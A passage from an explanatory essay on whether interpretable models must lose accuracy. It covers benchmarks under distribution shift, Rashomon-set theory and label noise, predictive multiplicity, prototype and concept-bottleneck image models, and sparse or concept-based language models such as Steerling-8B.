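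They also tested whether the weights identify the inputs that matter, using artificial data for which they knew the right inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, TICL3 scored 0.54 on average. LIME, a post hoc method like the one the bank could add to its network, averaged 0.71 when they applied it to TabICLv2. Unlike LIME's explanations of TabICLv2, TICL3's weights are always faithful to the model's last calculation, but they may still be a poor guide to what drives the outcome in the world.

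A third hybrid, *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), predicts with a weighted sum of features drawn from a neural network. It trains an ordinary network, then a second one, a sparse autoencoder, that re-expresses the first network's internal numbers as features, only some of which are active for each case. A separate program then looks for a rule that describes the cases in which each feature is most active, such as people aged 20 or under who work at most 24 hours a week.

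XNNTab scored about the same as XGBoost on two of seven datasets, one or two points lower on four, and more than six points lower on the seventh, which concerns types of forest. The score combines false positives and false negatives. A single prediction on the forest dataset used 115 active features on average, too many to keep in mind. The rules that describe the features are also incomplete. The rule about young people with short working hours covers only 43% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and some features have no rule. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable but acknowledge that the rules are post hoc.

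### Tests under distribution shift

All these accuracies come from test cases that resemble the training data. To test interpretable models on cases that differ from it, Billa and colleagues created two kinds of distribution shift. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases in the test data by up to a factor of two. For numerical outcomes, they removed a quarter of the range from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. For example, a model might train on all but the most expensive quarter of houses and then predict the prices of the houses left out.

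EBMs and symbolic regression stayed near the top for numerical outcomes, while decision trees fell in the ranking. For yes-or-no outcomes, the results were again too close to distinguish most of the methods. Only interpretable models were compared, so the results can help a hospital choose among them but don't justify choosing one over a black box.

Dimitriadis and colleagues built a GAM with smooth curves and a surface for every pair of inputs. It is only loosely interpretable, since a table with 20 inputs would need 190 surfaces. On 300 ordinary datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models for numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 for categorical ones. They then compared it with LightGBM, a black box, on 22 datasets with numerical outcomes. From each dataset, they removed a connected region that simpler models predicted badly, trained both models on the rest and tested them on the missing region.

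They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. R² fell for both models when they had to predict the missing region, but it fell less for the GAM on 18 of the 22 datasets. The median difference was 0.12 and the mean was 0.25, but two datasets contributed more than half of the total.

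This result is more directly relevant to severe errors than a comparison of accuracies, because R² depends on squared errors, so an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. The result suggests that the GAM was less prone to large errors where it had no data. But R² doesn't measure the harm an error does. Predicting too high a dose of a drug may be much more dangerous than predicting one that is too low by the same amount. Dimitriadis and colleagues also left out 13 datasets on which both models failed completely, and those may be the cases a safety engineer would worry about most. The researchers attribute the GAM's advantage to its smooth curves. An EBM's curves have steps, so it may not share the advantage.

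### What equal accuracy leaves open

The overlap between the models' errors matters here, as it does with Hinton's two surgeons. If an interpretable model and a black box are each right about 72% of 10,000 borrowers, each makes 2,800 errors. They may be wrong about the same 2,800 people, or about entirely different ones, in which case they disagree about 5,600. The FICO table is consistent with either possibility, and also with one model's errors costing the bank ten times as much as the other's.

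A finding of "no significant difference" also doesn't rule out a real difference. The FICO figures vary by about two points from one test to another, so a true gap of one point could easily go unnoticed. For a lender with a million applicants, one point means 10,000 more wrong decisions. A benchmark with a few hundred test cases per dataset may not detect a gap this small, yet London's objection to less accurate models would apply to it if the decisions were about cancer.

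Rare errors are even harder to compare. Eisenberg and colleagues tested each model on at most 400 rows at a time. By the rule of three, a model that made no severe errors in 400 cases could still make about 75 in every 10,000, so two models that look identical in such a test may have very different rates of severe errors.

A hospital can learn more by running both models on its own past patients and comparing the cases where they disagree. If the two are equally accurate overall but the foundation model misses more of the patients who later died, the hospital has a reason besides readability to choose the EBM. If the EBM misses more of them, its curves may help a doctor see why, and the hospital would then have to decide whether it can correct the EBM or should use the foundation model.

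## Why can a simple model be as accurate as a complex one?

On the FICO data, a decision tree with seven end points predicted defaults about as well as an eight-layer neural network. The main theory of why this happens starts from an observation by Breiman, who himself believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He noticed that a data set often has many different models with about the same error rate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin and her colleagues argue that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

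### How many good models are there?

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned Breiman's observation into something measurable. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, for example its share of errors, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a small margin θ,

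Rashomon set = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F

If the best tree gets 28% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that gets at most 29% wrong. If 1,000 out of 100,000 trees are in the set, the ratio is 1%.

Suppose 500 of those 100,000 trees are simple, and simple trees are as likely as the others to be good. The chance that none of the 500 is in the Rashomon set is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. Semenova and colleagues prove a result of this kind for simple models drawn at random, but they call the example artificial, since simple models aren't chosen at random in practice. The simple models might all lie in a part of the class that contains no good models.

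Their main argument therefore uses distances between models instead of chance. The distance between two models is a measure of how much their outputs differ across the possible inputs, and a ball of radius δ contains every model within distance δ of its centre. The argument has five steps:

1. Take a complex class of models and a simple class contained in it, such as deep trees and shallow trees.
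2. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ.
3. Fit as many balls of radius δ as possible into the Rashomon set without letting them overlap.
4. The centre of each ball is a good model, so by step 2 each ball contains a simple model.
5. The balls don't overlap, so these simple models are all different. If four balls fit, there are at least four simple models whose loss is within θ of the best.

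The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed constant K times the distance between two models. If K is 1 and δ is 0.01, replacing a complex model with its simple neighbour adds at most 0.01 to the loss. Without this assumption, a close neighbour could be much worse. The number of errors does not change smoothly if a model applies a threshold to a score, because a tiny change in the score can reverse a decision. The theorem therefore suits measures such as the squared error of a predicted probability better than it suits accuracy.

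Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check. The assumption in step 2 is especially demanding when there are many inputs. They cite a result for approximating smooth functions with N flat blocks on a fixed grid. With d inputs, the guaranteed distance between the function and its approximation shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many blocks. That is 1,024 times as many for ten inputs and over eight million times as many for FICO's 23. Yet seven flat pieces were enough to match the black boxes on the FICO data, which a general guarantee of this kind cannot explain. Presumably default depends mostly on a few inputs, or chance obscures any finer pattern.

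The theory suggests a test that usually takes less computing than searching for an accurate interpretable model. Semenova and colleagues found in their experiments that most standard algorithms performed similarly when the Rashomon set was large. If several algorithms reach nearly the same accuracy, an analyst therefore has some reason to search for such a model, though similar scores don't prove that one exists.

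### What noise does

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose that Rashomon sets are often large because outcomes are noisy, meaning the inputs do not fully determine them. For example, whether someone commits another crime within two years may depend on whether they find a job, which no one can know in advance.

The simplest kind of noise flips a share r of the labels at random. A model with a true error rate e then seems to be wrong in two situations. It may really be wrong on a case with a correct label, which happens in (1 − r)e of cases, or it may be right on a case with a flipped label, which happens in r(1 − e) of cases. Together these give

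observed error = r + (1 − 2r)e

The table applies this to a complex model with a true error rate of 5% and a simple one with a true error rate of 10%. The last column gives the standard error of each measured error rate on a test of 500 cases.

| Labels flipped | Complex model, observed error | Simple model, observed error | Gap, in points | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% | 5 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
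| 1% | 5.9% | 10.8% | 4.9 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 4 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| 30% | 32% | 34% | 2 | 2.1 |

With 30% of labels flipped, the gap is about the same size as the sampling error, so a test could easily rank the two models in the wrong order. If each model had its own test cases, it would take about 10,000 cases per model to see the difference as clearly as with 500 clean ones. Noise also makes the Rashomon set larger. With a two-point margin, the simple model is outside the set when the labels are clean and just inside it when 30% are flipped.

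Semenova and colleagues describe four steps that lead from noise to simple models. First, noise increases the variance of the loss. For the complex model in the table, the variance rises from 0.05 to 0.22. Second, higher variance tends to widen the gap between a model's performance in training and on new cases. Third, an analyst who sees this gap switches to a simpler class of models, which does better on new cases. The researchers simulated this step by adding noise to real data and choosing the depth of a tree by its performance on held-out cases, and they ended up with shallower trees. Fourth, simpler classes tend to have higher Rashomon ratios, so a still simpler model may be good enough. The researchers found this tendency on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

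They do not claim to have proved every step for all data, and the third step depends on what analysts do. But noise is common, and they cite reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real data sets are noisy.

The formula for the observed error is the same whether the noise is in the records or in the world, but the consequences differ. If clerks recorded 30% of diagnoses wrongly, the two models' true errors would still be 5% and 10%. The simple model would misdiagnose twice as many patients as the complex one, even though the test would barely show the difference.

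If the records are instead correct, but each patient has a 30% chance of the less likely outcome, then e is the share of patients for whom a model fails to predict the likelier outcome. The models really are wrong about 32% and 34% of patients. Most of the difference between them disappears because nobody could have predicted which patients would have the less likely outcome. A hospital cannot tell from accuracy figures alone whether its records are wrong or the outcomes are random, but it could ask experts to recheck a sample of the labels.

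### Noisy problems and near-certain ones

Rudin uses this theory to answer Breiman. He had criticized statisticians for treating a simple model as a true picture of nature, because the Rashomon effect means another model might fit equally well and give a different picture. Rudin thinks he overlooked what the effect implies about simplicity, and that by "simple" he meant only linear models and CART trees. A GAM can let the predicted risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off, which a linear model cannot do.

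Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had raised a similar objection in a comment on Breiman's paper. He reported that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac was an exception, but Rudin thinks its experience was typical.

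She limits her claim to noisy problems, though. If a picture contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", so there is almost no noise, and she accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems. This would help explain why huge networks dominate in images and language. She adds that these networks have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". That now looks too strong, since a tabular foundation model beat EBMs in the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, although some of those data sets may contain little noise.

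Label noise gives very little reason to expect that a simple model will match a black box that is right 99% of the time. If a model does better than chance, its observed error cannot be lower than the share of flipped labels, so at 99% accuracy at most 1% of the labels can be flipped. Even that much noise shrinks a five-point accuracy gap only to 4.9 points. Rare outcomes are an exception. If an illness affects 1% of people unpredictably, no complex model can do much better than one that calls everyone healthy. A simple model can also match the black box if the true pattern is simple, as it may be when one blood test is enough for a diagnosis.

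The amount of noise also depends on what people record. Defaults may look more random to a bank that has 23 facts about each borrower than to one that can see every transaction. As records become more detailed, a complex model may gain an advantage over a simple one.

### When interpretability has a cost

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has decided which models in a class count as interpretable, and they ask what happens when training must choose from that smaller group. A trained model's error has two parts:

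error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the group. Choosing from a smaller group can never reduce it, because the best model may no longer be available. Estimation error is the extra error from failing to pick the best model, since the training data are limited. A smaller group often reduces this part. The total can therefore go either way, as in this made-up example, in which the estimation error falls by a factor of ten when there are 100 times as many training cases:

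| Training cases | All models | Interpretable models only |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% + 12% = 22% | 15% + 4% = 19% |
| 20,000 | 10% + 1.2% = 11.2% | 15% + 0.4% = 15.4% |

Requiring an interpretable model improves the hospital's predictions when it has data on 200 patients, but lowers accuracy by 4.2 points when it has data on 20,000. With more data, the advantage of choosing from a smaller group of models eventually disappears, leaving only the difference in approximation error. The existence argument of Semenova and colleagues gives conditions under which that difference is small. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) likewise says the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

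Even if an accurate interpretable model exists, finding it may be impractical. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of an easily read rule that predicts disease when a patient meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn such rules, even when one of them fits the data perfectly. Learning becomes efficient if the algorithm may write the same rule as a long series of requirements, each met when the patient has at least one of three conditions, one taken from each list. The rewritten rule makes the same predictions, but if each list has five conditions, it has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 requirements, and hardly anyone could follow it.

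This is a proven drawback of interpretability, but it affects computing time rather than accuracy, and it concerns the hardest cases as the number of inputs grows. In practice the search may be quick. Rudin and colleagues report that finding the FICO tree took about eight seconds.

Bertsimas and colleagues measure the cost in accuracy directly. In *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), they treat a model as a series of steps that a reader takes in one at a time, such as the terms of a formula. The price of interpretability is the accuracy lost by limiting the number of steps. One of their examples predicts a child's age from height and weight, both on standardized scales:

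age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

Its mean squared error is 0.25. From their figures, the best formula that uses height alone has an error of about 0.42, so leaving out weight raises the error by about 0.17.

How much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable depends on how interpretability is defined, so a claim that it loses nothing, or three points, means little without a definition. Heavier children tend to be older, but weight has a negative sign in the formula because it corrects for height. Someone who reads the weight term first has a formula with an error of 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 from a formula with no terms. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore suggest also counting how accurate a model is after each step. By that standard, a longer series of steps may be more interpretable than a short one.

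These calculations assume that future cases resemble past ones. If they don't, a simple model can also be more accurate because it hasn't learned a pattern that is weaker in the new cases. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear model with a flexible one that has also learned a nonlinear pattern. Suppose one hospital's data show a steady rise in risk with age and a bump around 60. At a second hospital the rise is the same, but the bump is only 40% as high. The flexible model overestimates the bump by 60% of its original height, and the linear model misses the 40% that remains, so their squared errors are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16 and the linear model is more accurate. If the second hospital's bump were 80% as high, the ratio would be 0.04 to 0.64 and the flexible model would be more accurate.

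In this setting, the linear model is better whenever less than half of the nonlinear pattern carries over, but it isn't protected if the steady rise itself changes. Lin and colleagues also caution that research on Rashomon sets does not show that the simplest model is best in a new setting. The models in a Rashomon set did equally well on the old data but may perform very differently on new data.

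### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with nearly the same accuracy give different predictions for the same person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the resulting problem. If a bank refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, the bank cannot use accuracy to justify its choice of model.

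How often equally accurate models disagree varies widely. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several networks on medical images. The copies of each network differed only in the random starting values of their last layer, and almost all were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. The copies of one network disagreed on only 1.2% of blood cell images, but those of another disagreed on 50% of breast ultrasounds, so the diagnosis for half of those patients could depend on the random starting values.

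More accurate networks usually disagree less. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, under certain conditions, two networks trained from different random starts disagree about as often as each is wrong. If both are 99% accurate on 10,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, each makes 100 errors. If they also disagree on 100 patients, they share 50 errors, and each misdiagnoses 50 patients whom the other gets right. One network's 50 unshared errors may include more severe ones than the other's. Comparing the networks would not reveal the 50 shared errors. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every copy of a network got wrong.

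Models can also disagree little on a noisy problem. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 simple scoring systems for people released from prisons in Catalonia. The systems had similar accuracy but quite different weights. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people in the test, and two systems picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time. By their worst-case formula, that second figure could be as low as 54% for 78 models that each misclassify about 35% of people. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold between high and low risk. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement was high partly because they required every system to lower its score when a prisoner made progress and to have similar error rates across groups.

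*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measured the share of people whose predicted risk of re-arrest could change substantially if a court switched to a competing model. The share was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people, a difference that an average over everyone would not show.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest of their scores from the 78 systems, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In a test on 1,881 people, this would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people than a single scoring system trained only for accuracy, but missed about 77 more who returned to prison. Accuracy would have risen from 65% to 71%. The single system is still better if missing a reoffender does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as wrongly flagging someone.

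Models with equal accuracy may also rely on different inputs. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time in the FICO data. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of the interpretable two-layer model by only 1%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% and left the two-layer model's loss unchanged. If the outside agency changed its method, a bank using the boosted trees would probably suffer most, and it could not have foreseen this from the original accuracy figures.

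A large Rashomon set also gives people a choice of models. Algorithms can now list every good small tree for some data sets, and Rudin and colleagues show a tool for browsing the best 1,365 trees for the COMPAS data. A court could discard any tree that treats more past offences as a sign of lower risk. It could also look for the tree with the fewest severe errors, but a small test wouldn't identify it reliably. If every tree made three severe errors per test on average, each would have about a 5% chance of making none, so around 68 of the 1,365 would look safe by luck.

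## Can models of images and language be interpretable without losing accuracy?

A court can reject a decision tree that treats past offences as a sign of lower risk, because everyone knows what a past offence is. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a rule list trained on photographs might begin "if pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.6, predict sparrow". Anyone could follow that rule without being able to say whether it is sensible, and it might fail if the photographer moved the camera slightly. In Lipton's terms, the model would be simulatable but not decomposable. Single words mean more than single pixels, but not enough to judge a rule by, since "cancer" appears in both "signs of cancer" and "no signs of cancer".

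Designers of interpretable models for images and language therefore let a deep network turn the pixels or words into larger pieces, such as a bird's head or a topic, and require only that the model combine these pieces in a way people can follow. Such a model may be less accurate than an ordinary network, and its pieces may not represent what they seem to. Labels for pictures also contain little noise, so the theory of Rashomon sets gives less reason to expect a simple model to be as accurate as a complex one.

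### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, and Rudin was one of the team. They trained it to recognise 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes for each species. It classifies a new photograph in five steps:

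1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and turns each patch into a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. ProtoPNet measures the distance d between each patch's list and the list for each prototype.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The smaller the distance, the higher the score.
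4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which shows how strongly that part appears anywhere in the picture.
5. It multiplies these scores by weights, adds them up for each species and predicts the species with the highest total.

In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the patch that best matched the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, and the patch that best matched the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A birdwatcher can look at the patches and the prototypes and decide whether the comparison makes sense.

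The prototypes begin as lists of numbers that match no real picture. During training, the program replaces each one with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can view it as an image. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this replacement cannot change a correct prediction that the network made with enough confidence.

They compared ProtoPNet with ordinary versions of six networks, using photographs cropped to show the bird.

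| Underlying network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |

Adding prototypes made the two weakest networks more accurate and the other four less accurate. The best model with prototypes was 2.1 points less accurate than the best without them, which means 21 more mistakes in every 1,000 photographs. On cropped photographs, adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best rivals, but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three reached 80.8%, while the best rival that Chen and colleagues list reached 86.5%.

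### Do the prototypes mean what they seem to?

ProtoPNet's explanation is faithful in one sense, because the similarity scores are part of the calculation. But the scores measure similarity between lists of numbers that a deep network produced, which nobody can interpret. Two image patches may score as similar because both show a striped wing or because both have the same greenish light. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, discusses cases in which patches that a network scores as nearly identical look different to people.

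It can also be unclear which part of the photograph a prototype refers to. ProtoPNet draws a box by enlarging its coarse grid to the size of the photograph, but the numbers for one patch can depend on pixels outside that patch. *ProtoMask* (2025) cautions that such a box may not accurately reflect what the prototype has learned. Its method reduces this uncertainty by first dividing the photograph into parts, such as the head, but poor divisions led to many duplicate prototypes.

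Accuracy doesn't reveal these problems. *OPAL* (2026) tests a prototype network for consistency (roughly, whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different photographs) and stability (whether it stays there despite added random noise). Removing two components that keep the prototypes distinct and tied to single places reduced accuracy only slightly but made consistency and stability much worse. A hospital comparing the two versions by accuracy would see little difference, although a radiologist could rely on the explanations of only one.

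### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), first predicts concepts that people have chosen and named, then predicts the label from those concepts alone.

Suppose a hospital built one to detect collapsed lungs. The first part looks at an X-ray and gives each concept a score from 0 to 1. The second part computes

score = −2 + 3 × (lung edge visible) + 2 × (drain visible)

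and turns the result into a probability, as a GAM does. One patient has no drain, and the network gives the faint edge of her collapsed lung only 0.2. Her total is −1.4, which means a 20% chance of a collapsed lung. A radiologist who can see the edge changes 0.2 to 1, and the probability rises to 73%. She can also object to the weight on the drain, which is a sign of treatment.

The drain that misled the network in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues would therefore have been easy to spot in a concept bottleneck model, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand and marked it on the training X-rays. A concept bottleneck lets people check only the factors they have listed, which may not include the one that causes a severe error.

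The 2020 paper describes the error of its bottleneck models as comparable to that of standard networks. It also reports training a standard network to predict the concept labels alongside a bird's species, without requiring the network to base its answer on them. This reduced the network's error from 17.5% to 16.2%. A black box can therefore get some of the same benefit from concept labels as a bottleneck model, although a doctor could not correct the black box's concepts and see the diagnosis change.

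However, the later paper *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that forcing every prediction through the concepts often lowers accuracy. Some designers have added neurons that carry information around the bottleneck. This narrows the accuracy gap, but part of the prediction then depends on neurons that do not represent named concepts. The paper's method does not need these added neurons because it trains the second part of the model to imitate an opaque network.

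Information can also leak through the concept scores. If the second part of the model can infer something about the scanner from whether the score for "lung edge visible" is 0.62 or 0.58, the score contains information beyond the named concept. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) rounded every score to 0 or 1. Accuracy on birds fell substantially for a plain bottleneck model but hardly changed for models with a bypass. The loss is consistent with leakage but doesn't prove it, because rounding also removes legitimate information, such as a score of 0.6 that could reflect a blurred photograph.

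The most recent designs often start from a trained black box and rebuild its last step from concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to the original model's, with little further gain beyond about 300 concepts. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) tests its concept models on six image datasets against the black boxes used to train them. The concept models matched the black boxes on most datasets, were more accurate on flowers, and came within two points on dogs and skin lesions.

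This is strong evidence that, for a fixed list of classes, a concept layer need not reduce accuracy much. But a loss of up to two percentage points on skin lesions means up to 200 more errors in every 10,000 cases, and London would ask how many of them are missed cancers. *AnyBottle* is also cheap because it needs no people to label the concepts, but a concept can respond consistently to the same kind of image and still have a misleading name.

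### Language models with mostly zero weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Most use a design called the transformer. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each internal number affects many others and nobody can follow a line of reasoning through the network.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they removed most of the connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

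They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, carries the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

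Studying a second circuit led the researchers to an error in the model's output. The circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. With made-up numbers, two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates the two kinds of list. But two opening brackets in 100 tokens give 0.02, which is below the threshold. The researchers predicted that the model would get long nested lists wrong, and it did. Extra brackets in a comment also caused it to close a simple list with two brackets.

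The same trick with long lists worked on ordinary models of similar ability. This is one of the clearest cases of researchers finding a triggered error by reading a model instead of testing it. No number of tests on short lists would have revealed the problem. But the model was tiny, the task was chosen for its simplicity, and each circuit the researchers interpreted by hand took about a day's work.

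Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and therefore consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way.

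A small circuit may also be an inaccurate description of the model it came from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated the experiment on English stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. It then tested a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit that did this more than 95% of the time. That circuit had about 30 parts, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the search had assembled a new mechanism from the model's parts.

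In another test, the search used sentences about a man and a woman, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her". Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% on those sentences. Anyone relying on these circuits would have mispredicted the model's behaviour on new sentences. The paper attributes the failures to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some support to sparse training, finding that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

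### Language models built to be interpretable

Other designs keep most of the weights and restrict how information moves. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) separates the information that attention heads handle from the information that the rest of the network adds. In models with 29 million weights, keeping the heads fully independent increased the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, by 8%. Allowing limited communication between heads reduced the increase to 2.5%.

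*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with 32 channels in each layer, and each channel collects information related to one learned prototype. Some prototypes turned out to stand for ideas people can name, such as "woman". People have to work out what each prototype means from the words that activate it, because the prototypes are not stored examples like ProtoPNet's bird heads.

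Yordanov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model. In their largest test, the prototype model's perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an ordinary transformer of matching design. Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so this 14% difference corresponds to an increase in loss of about 4%, which is between the two figures from Kerce and Fox. An automated judge nevertheless preferred the prototype model's text. In smaller versions, the gap in perplexity grew from 15% to 34% when the models received eight times as much text at once.

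The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, with about eight billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used an automatic system to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before its output, the model rebuilds its internal numbers as a sum of three parts: the labelled concepts, about three times as many unlabelled concepts that emerge in training, and a remainder. Each possible next token then gets a score that is exactly the sum of three contributions:

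score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

If these contribute 4, 2 and 1 to the score for "asthma", the concepts account for 6/7 of the total, or 86%. The average over many of the base model's predictions was 87.6%. The remainder, on average about an eighth of each prediction, has no interpretation, and the 87.6% includes concepts that had no human label in training. Madsen and colleagues could have raised the figure to 100% by removing the remainder, but they kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

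Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the work, lists competing models of similar size and roughly how much computing was used to train them. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The last column, from the technical report, gives results on six tests after further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests | Average after instruction training |
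|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Steerling's average is 6.2 points below the mean of its six rivals. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, and without that test it falls one or two points behind both. LLaDA may be the most informative comparison, because it also learned by filling in blanked-out words and used only about twice as much computing as Steerling. LLaDA leads by 10 points before instruction training and by 21 afterwards.

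The models also differ in their training data, so these gaps can't be attributed to interpretability alone. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling saw too little mathematics and code at first, and that a poor training schedule damaged its general knowledge until a further round of training restored it. To isolate the effect of the concept layer, they trained smaller models with and without it on the same data. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. One reason is that the layer makes up a smaller share of the weights in larger models, about 89% in the smallest model but 4% in Steerling.

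If that holds for much larger models, it strongly supports Rudin's side. But nobody trained an eight-billion-weight version without the layer, so the loss of accuracy at that size is an extrapolation. Most of the network also remains a black box, and Guide Labs itself calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model". A user can see that the concept "respiratory illness" raised the score for "asthma", but not how the layers below classified the text as being about respiratory illness.

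### What research on finished models can explain

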